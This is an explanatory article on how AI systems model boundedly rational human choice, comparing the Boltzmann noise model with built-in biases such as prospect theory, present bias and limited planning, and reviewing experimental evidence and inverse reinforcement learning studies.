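# Modelling boundedly rational people in AI systems: fitting to data or building in irrationality

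## Why AI systems need a model of imperfect human choice

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, information and computing power. Under these limits, people often fail to make the best available choice, and their errors follow patterns. These patterns matter to designers of artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI systems must account for human decisions. For example, a navigation app ranks routes by what drivers seem to like, and a self-driving car may have to return control to a driver who is reading. Such a system needs a human model, the part that gives the probability of each action a person might take in a situation. Researchers disagree about how this model should represent human error, particularly whether to write the error in by hand or learn it from recorded behaviour.

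The idea of bounded rationality goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options and can always compute the best one, with a chooser who has the information and computing capacity of a real organism. Giarlotta and Petralia point out in *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024) that the phrase itself came two years later.

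One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that meets this threshold, without working out whether a better one would follow. Simon later called this satisficing. The threshold can also change. A run of offers just below it may lead the seller to ask for more, and a run of low bids may lead the seller to settle for less. Chess players take a similar shortcut. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and found that a player who searches only for clearly won positions could need to examine fewer than 100 of them. An observer can learn these shortcuts from people's behaviour. Anyone who knows the seller's threshold can predict which offer the seller will accept, and that the seller will keep missing better ones.

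In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) name three uses for a model of human behaviour: predicting what people will do, understanding what they prefer, and collaborating with them.

To predict behaviour, an AI system only needs to estimate what a person will do. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) describes models that forecast how long a driver will need to take back control of a car, given what the driver is doing at that moment. To understand preferences, a system has to infer what people want from what they do. The largest published case, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), is Google Maps. Its researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to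 24%. To collaborate, a system has to choose its own action based on what the person is likely to do next. Laidlaw and Dragan study this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. An AI cook does better if it can guess whether its human partner is about to fetch the bowl.

### Reward functions, planners and policies

Much of the debate uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function represents what a person wants by giving a score to each state or action. For a commuter, it might subtract a point for every minute in traffic and add one for a pleasant view. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. On a dry weekday, for example, the commuter might take road A with probability 0.8 and road B with probability 0.2.

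The planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assign "all the rationality, irrationality, and biases" of the person to the planner. The commuter's forgetfulness and false beliefs about traffic are part of the planner, while the wish to reach work quickly is part of the reward function.

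Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This is useful for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where people can show what they want more easily than a programmer can write it down as a score. But the inference only works if the system already has some model of how the person plans. A driver who sits in the same traffic jam every morning may like the road or may not know of a better one. The record of trips is the same in both cases, so the system's conclusion depends on what its designers assumed about the driver's planning.

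### The Boltzmann rule

The simplest assumption is a perfect planner, which always takes the best action. It breaks down on ordinary data. A perfect commuter who preferred road A would take it every day under the same conditions, so a single trip on road B would have probability zero and the model could not account for it. Researchers therefore add noise, most often through Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person picks better actions more often:

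P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of an action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. An action's value includes its immediate reward and the reward it can lead to later. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. Choice is random at β = 0 and becomes perfect as β grows towards infinity. In between, larger losses in value make a mistake rarer. With β = 1, a person takes the worse of two options about 27% of the time if the gap in value is 1, and about 5% if the gap is 3.

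The Boltzmann rule takes its name from statistical mechanics, but it has its roots in psychology. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) proposed an axiom that implies a simple ratio rule. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths, as Decision Science News puts it. Setting each strength to exp(β × value) gives the Boltzmann formula.

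*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives, in Luce's spirit, why the function should be exponential rather than some other increasing function. Suppose the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, while the differences in value add up. Only an exponential turns sums into products like this and also makes better options likelier. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, other increasing functions would also work.

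The rule can also be read as a theory of bounded rationality in its own right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions a justification in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best, so they stop before they are certain. Partly for such reasons and partly for convenience, the rule has become the default in reinforcement learning. It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers.

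For example, a commuter who takes road A to work eight times and road B twice chooses A at odds of 4 to 1. Under the formula, the odds equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is the value of road A minus the value of road B, so β × gap = ln 4, or about 1.39. The inferred gap is therefore about 1.39 if the designers assume β = 1, and about 0.69 if they assume β = 2.

Both versions give road A a probability of exactly 80%, so no further record of the same choice could distinguish them. The first describes a commuter who cares a good deal about which road they take but is somewhat careless, and the second describes one who cares half as much but is more careful. Pitis states the general result that choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so a claim about the "right" β is meaningless until something else fixes that scale.

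This is harmless if the system only has to predict the next trip, but it matters when the system weighs the road against something whose value it knows from another source. Suppose a new toll on road A costs the commuter 1 unit. A route planner built with β = 1 still recommends road A, since 1.39 is more than 1, but one built with β = 2 recommends road B.

The two trips on road B need not be mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists arrived at the same formula by assuming that the commuter is fully rational and always takes the best option, but knows about things the observer does not, such as an errand near road B.

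### What random slips leave out

Adding noise to a model of human choice is a fairly specific assumption about how people err. For any β above zero, the better of two actions is always more likely to be chosen, so the model can represent random mistakes but not a systematic tendency to choose the worse action.

The standard Boltzmann model of human choice cannot represent habits. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, and the system correctly represents the person as wanting a short walk, but for four days the person takes route A. The model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it assumes that each choice depends only on the current situation, not on past choices. In some of the environments Laidlaw and Dragan tested, the model predicted people's choices no better than random guessing.

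One could fix the prediction by changing the reward function and concluding that the person likes route A. That would sometimes be correct, but the person may never have tried route B, in which case the system has recorded a habit as a preference.

The Boltzmann rule also treats every option as separate, no matter how similar some of them are. Pitis considers eleven equally good chatbot answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the ten paraphrases about 91% of the total probability and the other answer about 9%, although a reader would see only two answers to choose from.

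*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example of an error that cannot be modelled as noise. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that assumed the student planned perfectly would have to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. The real explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who described it, observed that writers and scientists make this mistake even with "considerable experience of past failures".

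Boltzmann noise does not help here, because random error has no consistent direction. If a student who wants to be on time can start either early enough or too late, the formula gives the late start a probability of at most one half, whatever the value of β. The model cannot account for a student who is late with four papers out of five, unless the system decides that the student prefers to be late. Shah and colleagues point out that a system that assumes random error cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

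Designers who know about the planning fallacy can build it into a model. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (2021) does so by multiplying the nominal length of each task by a single constant, initially set to 1.39. This would turn the student's two weeks into about nineteen days, which is closer to the truth but still too short. The student had a month and missed the deadline, so the right constant would have been above two. Designers who identify the right bias still need to know how strong it is in a given person.

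Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that attributes the student's behaviour to an excessive preference for immediate rewards. The system might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Building in, fitting, or both

In a built-in model of human choice, the designers specify the form of irrationality themselves and fit at most a few numbers to data, such as β or the planning-fallacy constant. Supporters argue that such a model needs few observations and that, if the specified form is right, it also applies to situations for which there is no data.

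A fitted model is learned from recorded behaviour, usually with a neural network. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict a person's next action from the situation. Supporters of fitted models argue that nobody has a complete list of human biases, and that a network can learn patterns no theorist has identified.

A hybrid model keeps a theory of choice or planning and adds patterns learned from behaviour. Shah and colleagues called for this kind of "middle ground" after they tried to learn a person's planner with a neural network, which lost more in accuracy than it gained from flexibility.

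Choosing the model that predicts best is enough for some purposes, but a model may predict well and still be a poor guide to what people want. A network trained on the student's last twenty papers might forecast the next missed deadline to the day. That forecast would be equally compatible with a student who wants to be on time but plans badly and one who plans well but does not mind being late.

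Shah and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which a system watching a person pursue a goal perfectly could conclude that the person wants the exact opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. The system would still predict every action correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation alone cannot remove this kind of ambiguity. A calendar assistant would need to suggest an earlier start date under one reading of the student and send no reminder under the other.

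## What experiments show about how people decide

Psychologists have named about 200 cognitive biases since the 1950s, according to *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022). A model of people has to match at least the ones that experimenters have measured closely, which concern how people treat risk and delay, how far they reason about each other, and how far ahead they plan.

### Risk

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between hypothetical gambles. In one problem, 80% of 95 people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000.

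Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this switch. If a person values 3,000 at more than 0.8 times the value of 4,000, then 0.25 times the value of 3,000 must be more than 0.2 times the value of 4,000. Boltzmann noise does not explain the switch either. If everyone shared the same values, noise could bring both majorities closer to one half, but it could not reverse one of them.

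Prospect theory changes two parts of the standard account. Its value function scores gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and is steeper for losses. Its weighting function turns each probability into a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. In a 1992 paper, Tversky and Kahneman estimated both functions from the choices of 25 graduate students. For gains, they found:

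value of x = x^0.88

weight of p = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

A 10% chance of $25 pays $2.50 on average. The weight of 10% is about 0.186 and the value of $25 is about 17.0, so the gamble scores about 3.17, the same as a sure payment of $3.70. The typical student in the study would therefore turn down $3 to keep the gamble. A 90% chance of $25 pays $22.50 on average, but the same formulas make it worth only about $17.

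The pattern reverses for losses. People pay extra to avoid an unlikely loss and gamble to escape a likely one. Researchers call the four cases the fourfold pattern. People also show loss aversion, which means they give losses more weight than gains. Someone who weights losses twice as heavily as gains will refuse a coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10, although it pays $2.50 on average, and will accept only if the prize is more than $20.

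These findings have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Kahneman and Tversky had drawn their conclusions from 13 comparisons between pairs of problems, and 12 of these replicated in the pooled data. But most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reversal between gains and losses, which appeared in 73% of the tests across countries.

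Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in the replication, and expected utility theory for about 44%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards prospect theory, because any choice that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory. But close to half of all choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory.

### Delay

Many people would take $100 today over $110 next week, but would rather have $110 in 53 weeks than $100 in 52. They show present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes a common model of this bias, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It multiplies the value of all later rewards by a constant below 1, in addition to any ordinary discount for waiting.

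If the constant is 0.9 and there is no other discount, next week's $110 is worth $99 today, so the person takes the $100. A year in advance, both rewards are in the future, so the $110 is worth $99 and the $100 is worth $90. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when the date arrives.

The size of the bias depends on whether people are choosing about money or work. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had about 100 students divide both money and tedious computer work between earlier and later dates. They estimated a constant of about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for work, where 1 means no bias. One likely reason for the difference is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, but they do have to do the work on the day they choose.

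Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same method, in which people divide rewards between dates. They found present bias on average, but the estimates varied widely. The type of reward explained more of this variation than anything else. They also found modest signs of selective reporting, and the type of reward explained less of the variation after they corrected for it. A single constant from the literature is therefore a weak guide to how a particular person will handle a particular task. For example, a student who is patient about money may still put off writing a paper.

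### Reasoning about others and planning ahead

When people predict what others will do, most reason only a step or two. Rosemarie Nagel tested this in 1995 with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 22. Each further step lowers the number, and perfect reasoners who expect perfect reasoning from everyone else all pick 0.

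Nagel's players guessed about 37 on average in the first round, with clusters near 33 and 22. A player who guessed 0 would have lost. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) later fitted a model of such reasoning to many games and found that an average of about 1.5 steps described most of them well. An AI system that expects people to reason perfectly, with an occasional slip, would predict these guesses badly, because most of them were far above 0.

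Planning has similar limits. Johnson, Camerer, Sen and Rymon (2002) had pairs of people bargain over $5. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, the sum fell to $2.50 and the second player made an offer. If the first player rejected that, the sum fell to $1.25 and the first player made the final offer. Players can solve the game by working backwards from the last round. The first player could keep nearly all of the final $1.25, so the second player would have to offer about that much in the middle round, leaving $1.25 for themselves. The first player therefore needs to offer only about $1.25 at the start.

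Actual first offers averaged a little over $2. Generosity could have explained this, so the experimenters checked whether players were planning ahead. They hid the three sums behind boxes on a screen and found that players sometimes made an offer without opening the boxes for the later rounds. Offers fell somewhat when players knew they faced a selfish computer program, and came close to $1.25 once players had learned to work backwards. Fairness and limited planning both seem to have contributed to the original offers, but the experimenters could not have worked out how much each contributed from the offers alone.

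How far ahead people plan also changes with practice. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They modelled each player as searching a limited number of moves ahead and sometimes overlooking part of the board. Stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in data from over a million users of a mobile version. A model fitted to beginners would therefore underestimate how far ahead the same people plan after a few months of practice.

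### Differences between people, and within one person

Few individuals show every pattern that appears in the average. Ruggeri and colleagues counted how many of each participant's choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, and the most common count was five out of 13 comparisons. No demographic variable consistently predicted people's choices, so a system needs data on a person's own choices, not just their age or sex, to learn much about their attitude to risk.

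Those choices are not stable either. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) used choices13k, a large dataset of choices between gambles. Each participant answered the same question five times in a row. In the 948 questions that offered a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with a similar average payout, roughly 30% to 60% of participants changed their answer at least once, depending on the question.

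This limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose everyone has a favourite of two options and picks the other at the same rate, independently each time. A slip rate of 7% would make about 30% of people inconsistent over five attempts, and a rate of 17% would make about 60% inconsistent. Even a model given everyone's favourite would then get 7 to 17% of individual choices wrong. The limit on accuracy may be lower still, because people who see a question five times in a row can repeat their last answer and so appear more consistent. It is easier to predict what share of a large group will choose each option, because individual slips matter less.

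Noise also depends on the question. Enke and Graeber found more inconsistency for gambles with more widely spread payouts (a correlation of 0.53), although the gap in average payout was small throughout. The Boltzmann rule with a single β makes noise depend only on the gap in value, so it would need a lower β for questions that are harder to think about to match these data.

### Preferences or mistakes?

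A model can reproduce the fourfold pattern without showing whether people like risk in some situations and dislike it in others, or are just bad at valuing gambles. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to distinguish these explanations by removing the risk from the gambles.

Participants stated how much various sets of 100 boxes were worth to them. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one box, chosen at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, so this set always paid $22.50. Attitudes to risk cannot affect the value of a mirror, so any answer other than $22.50 is an error.

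The 673 participants nevertheless treated the two versions much alike. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.62 in the main experiment). Only 14% showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, as a pure theory of risk preferences predicts. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is error that arises because lotteries are hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat it as a preference.

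Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu objected that many participants had not understood the task, a case Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. Three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got them all right, the median answer for mirrors was correct, while the median answers for lotteries followed prospect theory. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

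Confusion could also produce the fourfold pattern by itself. A participant who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will give about $12.50 on average. That is too much for a set worth $2.50 and too little for one worth $22.50, which is the pattern prospect theory predicts for gains. The same person would make these errors with both lotteries and mirrors, so confusion could explain the correlation too.

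Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they worked through them. He also showed that the choice between means and medians matters. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the mean answers for mirrors still followed prospect theory in every task, as did about three quarters of the individual errors. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended using medians.

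Both sets of results can be true at once. If just over half of the participants value a mirror correctly and most of the others err in the same direction, the median valuation is unbiased but the mean is not. A large minority would then be making the errors that Oprea described, though the typical attentive participant would not.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with over 4,000 participants across several experiments. People chose between a sure payment and a chance of winning $30. The sure payment was $1 above the gamble's average payout in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so a person who cared only about the average would choose the sure payment 50% of the time. In the tasks without risk, a certain payment equal to the gamble's average replaced the gamble, but participants had to work out how much it was.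 The table shows the share of choices for the sure payment, or for its counterpart in the tasks without risk.

| Version of the experiment | Tasks with risk | Tasks without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants described the options after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Format close to Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Same format, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

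Caution in the risky tasks hardly changed across versions. In the tasks without risk, it mostly disappeared once people understood that the payment wasn't random. Participants' descriptions also suggest that this misunderstanding explains the caution. In the 12% of tasks without risk where they described the payment as random, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the others.

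Even with the reminder, people still chose the smaller payment 27% of the time, but these errors had little consistent direction and looked much more like the random slips that the Boltzmann rule assumes. This is good evidence that confusion produced much of the similarity between lotteries and mirrors. It is less direct evidence about loss aversion and the overvaluing of small chances, because Bernheim and colleagues studied general caution and the common ratio effect, which is the tendency to take more risk when all the probabilities shrink by the same factor. Kahneman and Tversky's participants showed this tendency.

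The experiment also does not show that caution about real risks is a considered preference. People may make errors with lotteries that they do not make with sums. *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) points out that Kahneman and Tversky expected their theory to have "normatively unacceptable consequences", and traced the theory to general habits of perception that also apply where there is no risk. Wakker therefore thinks that a fourfold pattern in mirrors would support prospect theory. Oprea, in a reply to Data Colada, likewise says that he does not reject the theory as a description of behaviour, so the remaining disagreement is about what it describes.

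Asking people about their odd choices has not settled whether these are mistakes or unusual tastes. Bernheim and colleagues asked participants why they were less than fully confident in their risky choices. For half of these choices, the main reason was that they could not know what they would receive, which does not indicate a mistake. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where participants gave that reason, they said that the risk made them unsure which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber suggest that many odd choices reflect people's imperfect knowledge of their own preferences, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes. For example, few people could say exactly what a 75% chance of $80 is worth to them.

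More kinds of evidence point to error in choices that involve delay. Enke and Graeber cite four findings from their earlier work on choices between sooner and later payments. People whose impatience was strongest in the short run were less sure of their decisions and less consistent when they repeated them. They also made similar errors in matching calculations that involved no delay, and the pattern became stronger when the experimenters made the problems more complicated. The finding about matching calculations relies on the same kind of comparison as Oprea's mirrors, so it may have the same weakness, but the other three do not rely on that comparison. They concern money, however, so they are weaker evidence about work, where present bias is stronger.

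### Shortcuts that are worth taking

Resource-rational analysis offers another way to understand biases. Lieder and Griffiths set it out in a 2020 paper of that name, which builds on Simon's idea of bounded rationality. It assumes that people use the mental strategy with the best balance of results and effort:

best strategy = the one with the highest (expected value of the outcome − cost of the computation)

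A strategy that looks careless may do better under this formula. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) studies a person who decides by imagining how things might turn out. Suppose option A is the better one with probability 0.7, and each imagined outcome favours A with the same probability. A person who imagines one outcome and acts on it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A person who imagines three and follows the majority is right about 61% of the time. Tripling the effort gains about three percentage points, so someone with many small decisions to make does better to imagine one outcome and go on to the next decision.

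This person may care a great deal about the result but have little time, yet an observer who sees them choose the worse option in 42% of cases might conclude that they do not care much. The theory also predicts that people will think longer when more is at stake and rely more on shortcuts when they are tired or rushed. A fixed β cannot represent these changes.

The main weakness of the approach is that nobody can directly observe how much effort thinking takes. A researcher who is free to set this value after seeing the behaviour can make almost any bias look sensible. The theory is more convincing when the researcher estimates the effort in one task and uses that estimate to predict behaviour in another.

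Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information and goals, but could always work out the best option, would have chosen differently. By this definition, a person can be right to use a shortcut and still benefit from an assistant that does the full calculation.

Suppose an AI assistant manages someone's insurance. The person has always paid $3 to cover a 10% chance of losing $25, although the average loss is only $2.50. Prospect theory predicts these purchases well. If the extra 50 cents buys peace of mind, the assistant should renew the policy. If the person has misjudged a small probability, or never had time to do the calculation, the assistant should point out the cost and suggest dropping the cover.

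## The case for building in a stated form of irrationality

Supporters of built-in models want designers to specify how people go wrong, so that a system can infer what people want even from their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system that allows only for random mistakes may predict this person's behaviour well, but it will infer that they want to smoke. A system whose human model includes temptation can predict the same behaviour and infer that the person would rather not smoke.

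A model with a stated bias also needs little data. Once designers have chosen a formula for temptation, a few of a person's choices may be enough to estimate its strength, because the system only has to find one number rather than learn a whole pattern of behaviour. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), a study of robots that work with people, criticises learned human models for needing too much data.

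Designers can also inspect the system's estimate. If it implies that someone would give up $1,000 next week for $10 today, the designers can see that something has gone wrong.

Finally, the form of the bias should carry over to new situations. Someone who gives in to a doughnut before lunch may also stay up to watch another episode of a show, and a system with the bias built in could predict this without data on their evenings. The strength of the bias carries over less reliably, since people show more present bias about work than about money.

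### Changing one term of the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a systematic way to write biases down. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning ahead, which values a situation by the next reward plus the value of whatever follows:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

Here, s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is a possible next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s, r is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum averages over the possible next states, and "max" picks the action with the highest average. Each state's value depends on the values of the states after it, so a computer starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

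Chan and colleagues created biased planners by changing one term at a time. Replacing the maximum with the Boltzmann rule gives someone who makes random slips. Changing the probabilities gives an optimist or a pessimist:

believed P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)])

An optimist (ω above 0) inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a pessimist (ω below 0) inflates the probability of bad ones. Suppose a person can take a sure reward of 4 or a 30% chance of 10. The gamble is worth 3 on average, so a rational person takes the sure reward. An optimist with ω = 0.1 multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7 and so believes the chance of winning is about 54%. The gamble now seems worth 5.4, so the optimist takes it.

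Changing the reward gives a person who is especially sensitive to losses:

perceived reward = log(1 + r) for a gain, and −c × log(1 + |r|) for a loss

The logarithm makes each extra unit matter less, and c sets how much more losses count than gains. The formula is a simplified version of prospect theory that leaves out probability weighting.

Changes to discounting produce short-sighted people. The simplest are to lower γ or to stop the calculation after a few steps. Chan and colleagues also included hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at the start of a delay and more slowly later on:

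V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)] / [1 + k × V(s′)]

### Reading a preference through temptation

The more common formula for hyperbolic discounting divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how quickly value falls. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and a person can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days:

100 / (1 + 0.2 × 30) = 14.3

110 / (1 + 0.2 × 31) = 15.3

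The person plans to wait for the $110. But on day 30, the $100 is available immediately and worth the full 100, while the $110 is a day away and worth 110 / 1.2 = 91.7, so the person takes the $100. With these numbers, the preference switches when the $100 is five days away.

A constant discount factor cannot produce this change of mind. As *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains, it makes the relative value of two rewards depend only on the time between them, not on how far away they are. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow would then also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31 days. The formula that Chan and colleagues used has the same limitation in this example, because it gives each future state a single value regardless of when the person thinks about it.

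Evans and colleagues track delay separately, so their model can represent people who change their minds. A naive planner expects to follow today's plan, while a sophisticated planner foresees the temptation to abandon it and plans accordingly.

They illustrate this with people walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but just before she gets there she goes into a doughnut shop, though an identical one was closer to her starting point. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to the closer shop, and if she had simply preferred the café, she would have walked on. Her route makes sense if she is a naive planner who prefers the café but gives in when doughnuts are close.

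A simplified version shows how much we can learn from a single walk. Suppose k is 1 per step and doughnuts are worth 10. The closer doughnut shop is 4 steps from the start, the one on Alice's route is 5, and the café is 7.

At the start, the closer shop is worth 10 / 5 = 2 to Alice. She sets off for the café only if its value divided by 8 is more than 2, so the café must be worth more than 16. At the door of the other doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth the full 10 and the café is still 2 steps away. She goes in only if the café's value divided by 3 is less than 10, so the café must be worth less than 30. An observer who knows k can therefore conclude that Alice values the café more than the doughnuts, even though she ate the doughnuts.

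The system that Evans and colleagues built infers k from the observed route. It takes many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner, and calculates how likely each one is to produce that route. Often more than one explanation fits. For example, Beth, a sophisticated planner, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts. But if there is a closed noodle shop on that route, her choice could also be explained by her heading there without knowing it was closed.

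In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two occasions and took the long route to the café on a third. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The model that did allow for it gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are only slightly above half, and nobody could check the answer because the person was fictional. When 71 other participants explained a single route in their own words, they cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

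### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues found that a bias can make a person's wishes easier to infer, as long as the observer knows what the bias is.

One experiment used 20 random planning problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a particular bias acted for up to 30 steps, and an observer who knew the exact bias calculated the probability of each candidate. With enough steps, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one setting that revealed the true reward function better than perfect rationality did, and strong optimism revealed it best.

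Rational behaviour can reveal little about a person's rewards because it is often the same for many different rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, 2 or 3 and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the rewarded action, so an observer learns nothing about the size of the reward. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes that action about 73% of the time if the reward is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. An observer who knows β can work out the reward from these frequencies.

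Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly under all four, so the observer gave the true function a probability of about 25% (a geometric average), no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the observer's probability for the true function rose to about 50%.

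In Chan and colleagues' study, an observer that wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational did much worse, and the loss of accuracy was far larger than the differences between biases. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities.

In one example, a person can walk to either of two rewards but plans only a few steps ahead, so they don't consider the more distant one. An observer who assumes that the person plans fully but makes random mistakes will conclude that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one, even though it may be.

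Knowing the bias roughly was often enough to avoid such errors. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed random slips. So did an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed limit on planning.

Chan and colleagues simulated the people in all these experiments. They explain that researchers cannot assign a bias to a volunteer, or check an inferred reward function against what the volunteer wants. The results show how much a system could gain from the right model, but not how easily designers could find that model for real people.

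### Tests with real people

Researchers can at least check whether a built-in bias improves predictions of what real people do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people consider all future rewards. Kim and colleagues assumed instead that people look a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number depends on the situation.

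In tests on road layouts and traffic not used for training, the model's top prediction matched pedestrians' next action 65% of the time and drivers' 72% of the time, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method.

The designers specified only that people look a limited distance ahead, and neural networks learned the reward function and how far ahead people looked in each situation. Specifying this form still made the results interpretable, and measures based on the estimated planning depth correlated with people's self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

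Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply a similar idea to attention. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not have noticed the cyclist, and a system that models attention can allow for this possibility. The researchers tested their method on simulated drivers in real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo.

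Kwon and colleagues used a built-in model to control a robot arm that stacked cups with a human partner. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. The Boltzmann rule predicts that people will slightly favour the unstable tower, so the robot using this rule reached for that tower's first cup. But people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and the robot often got in their way.

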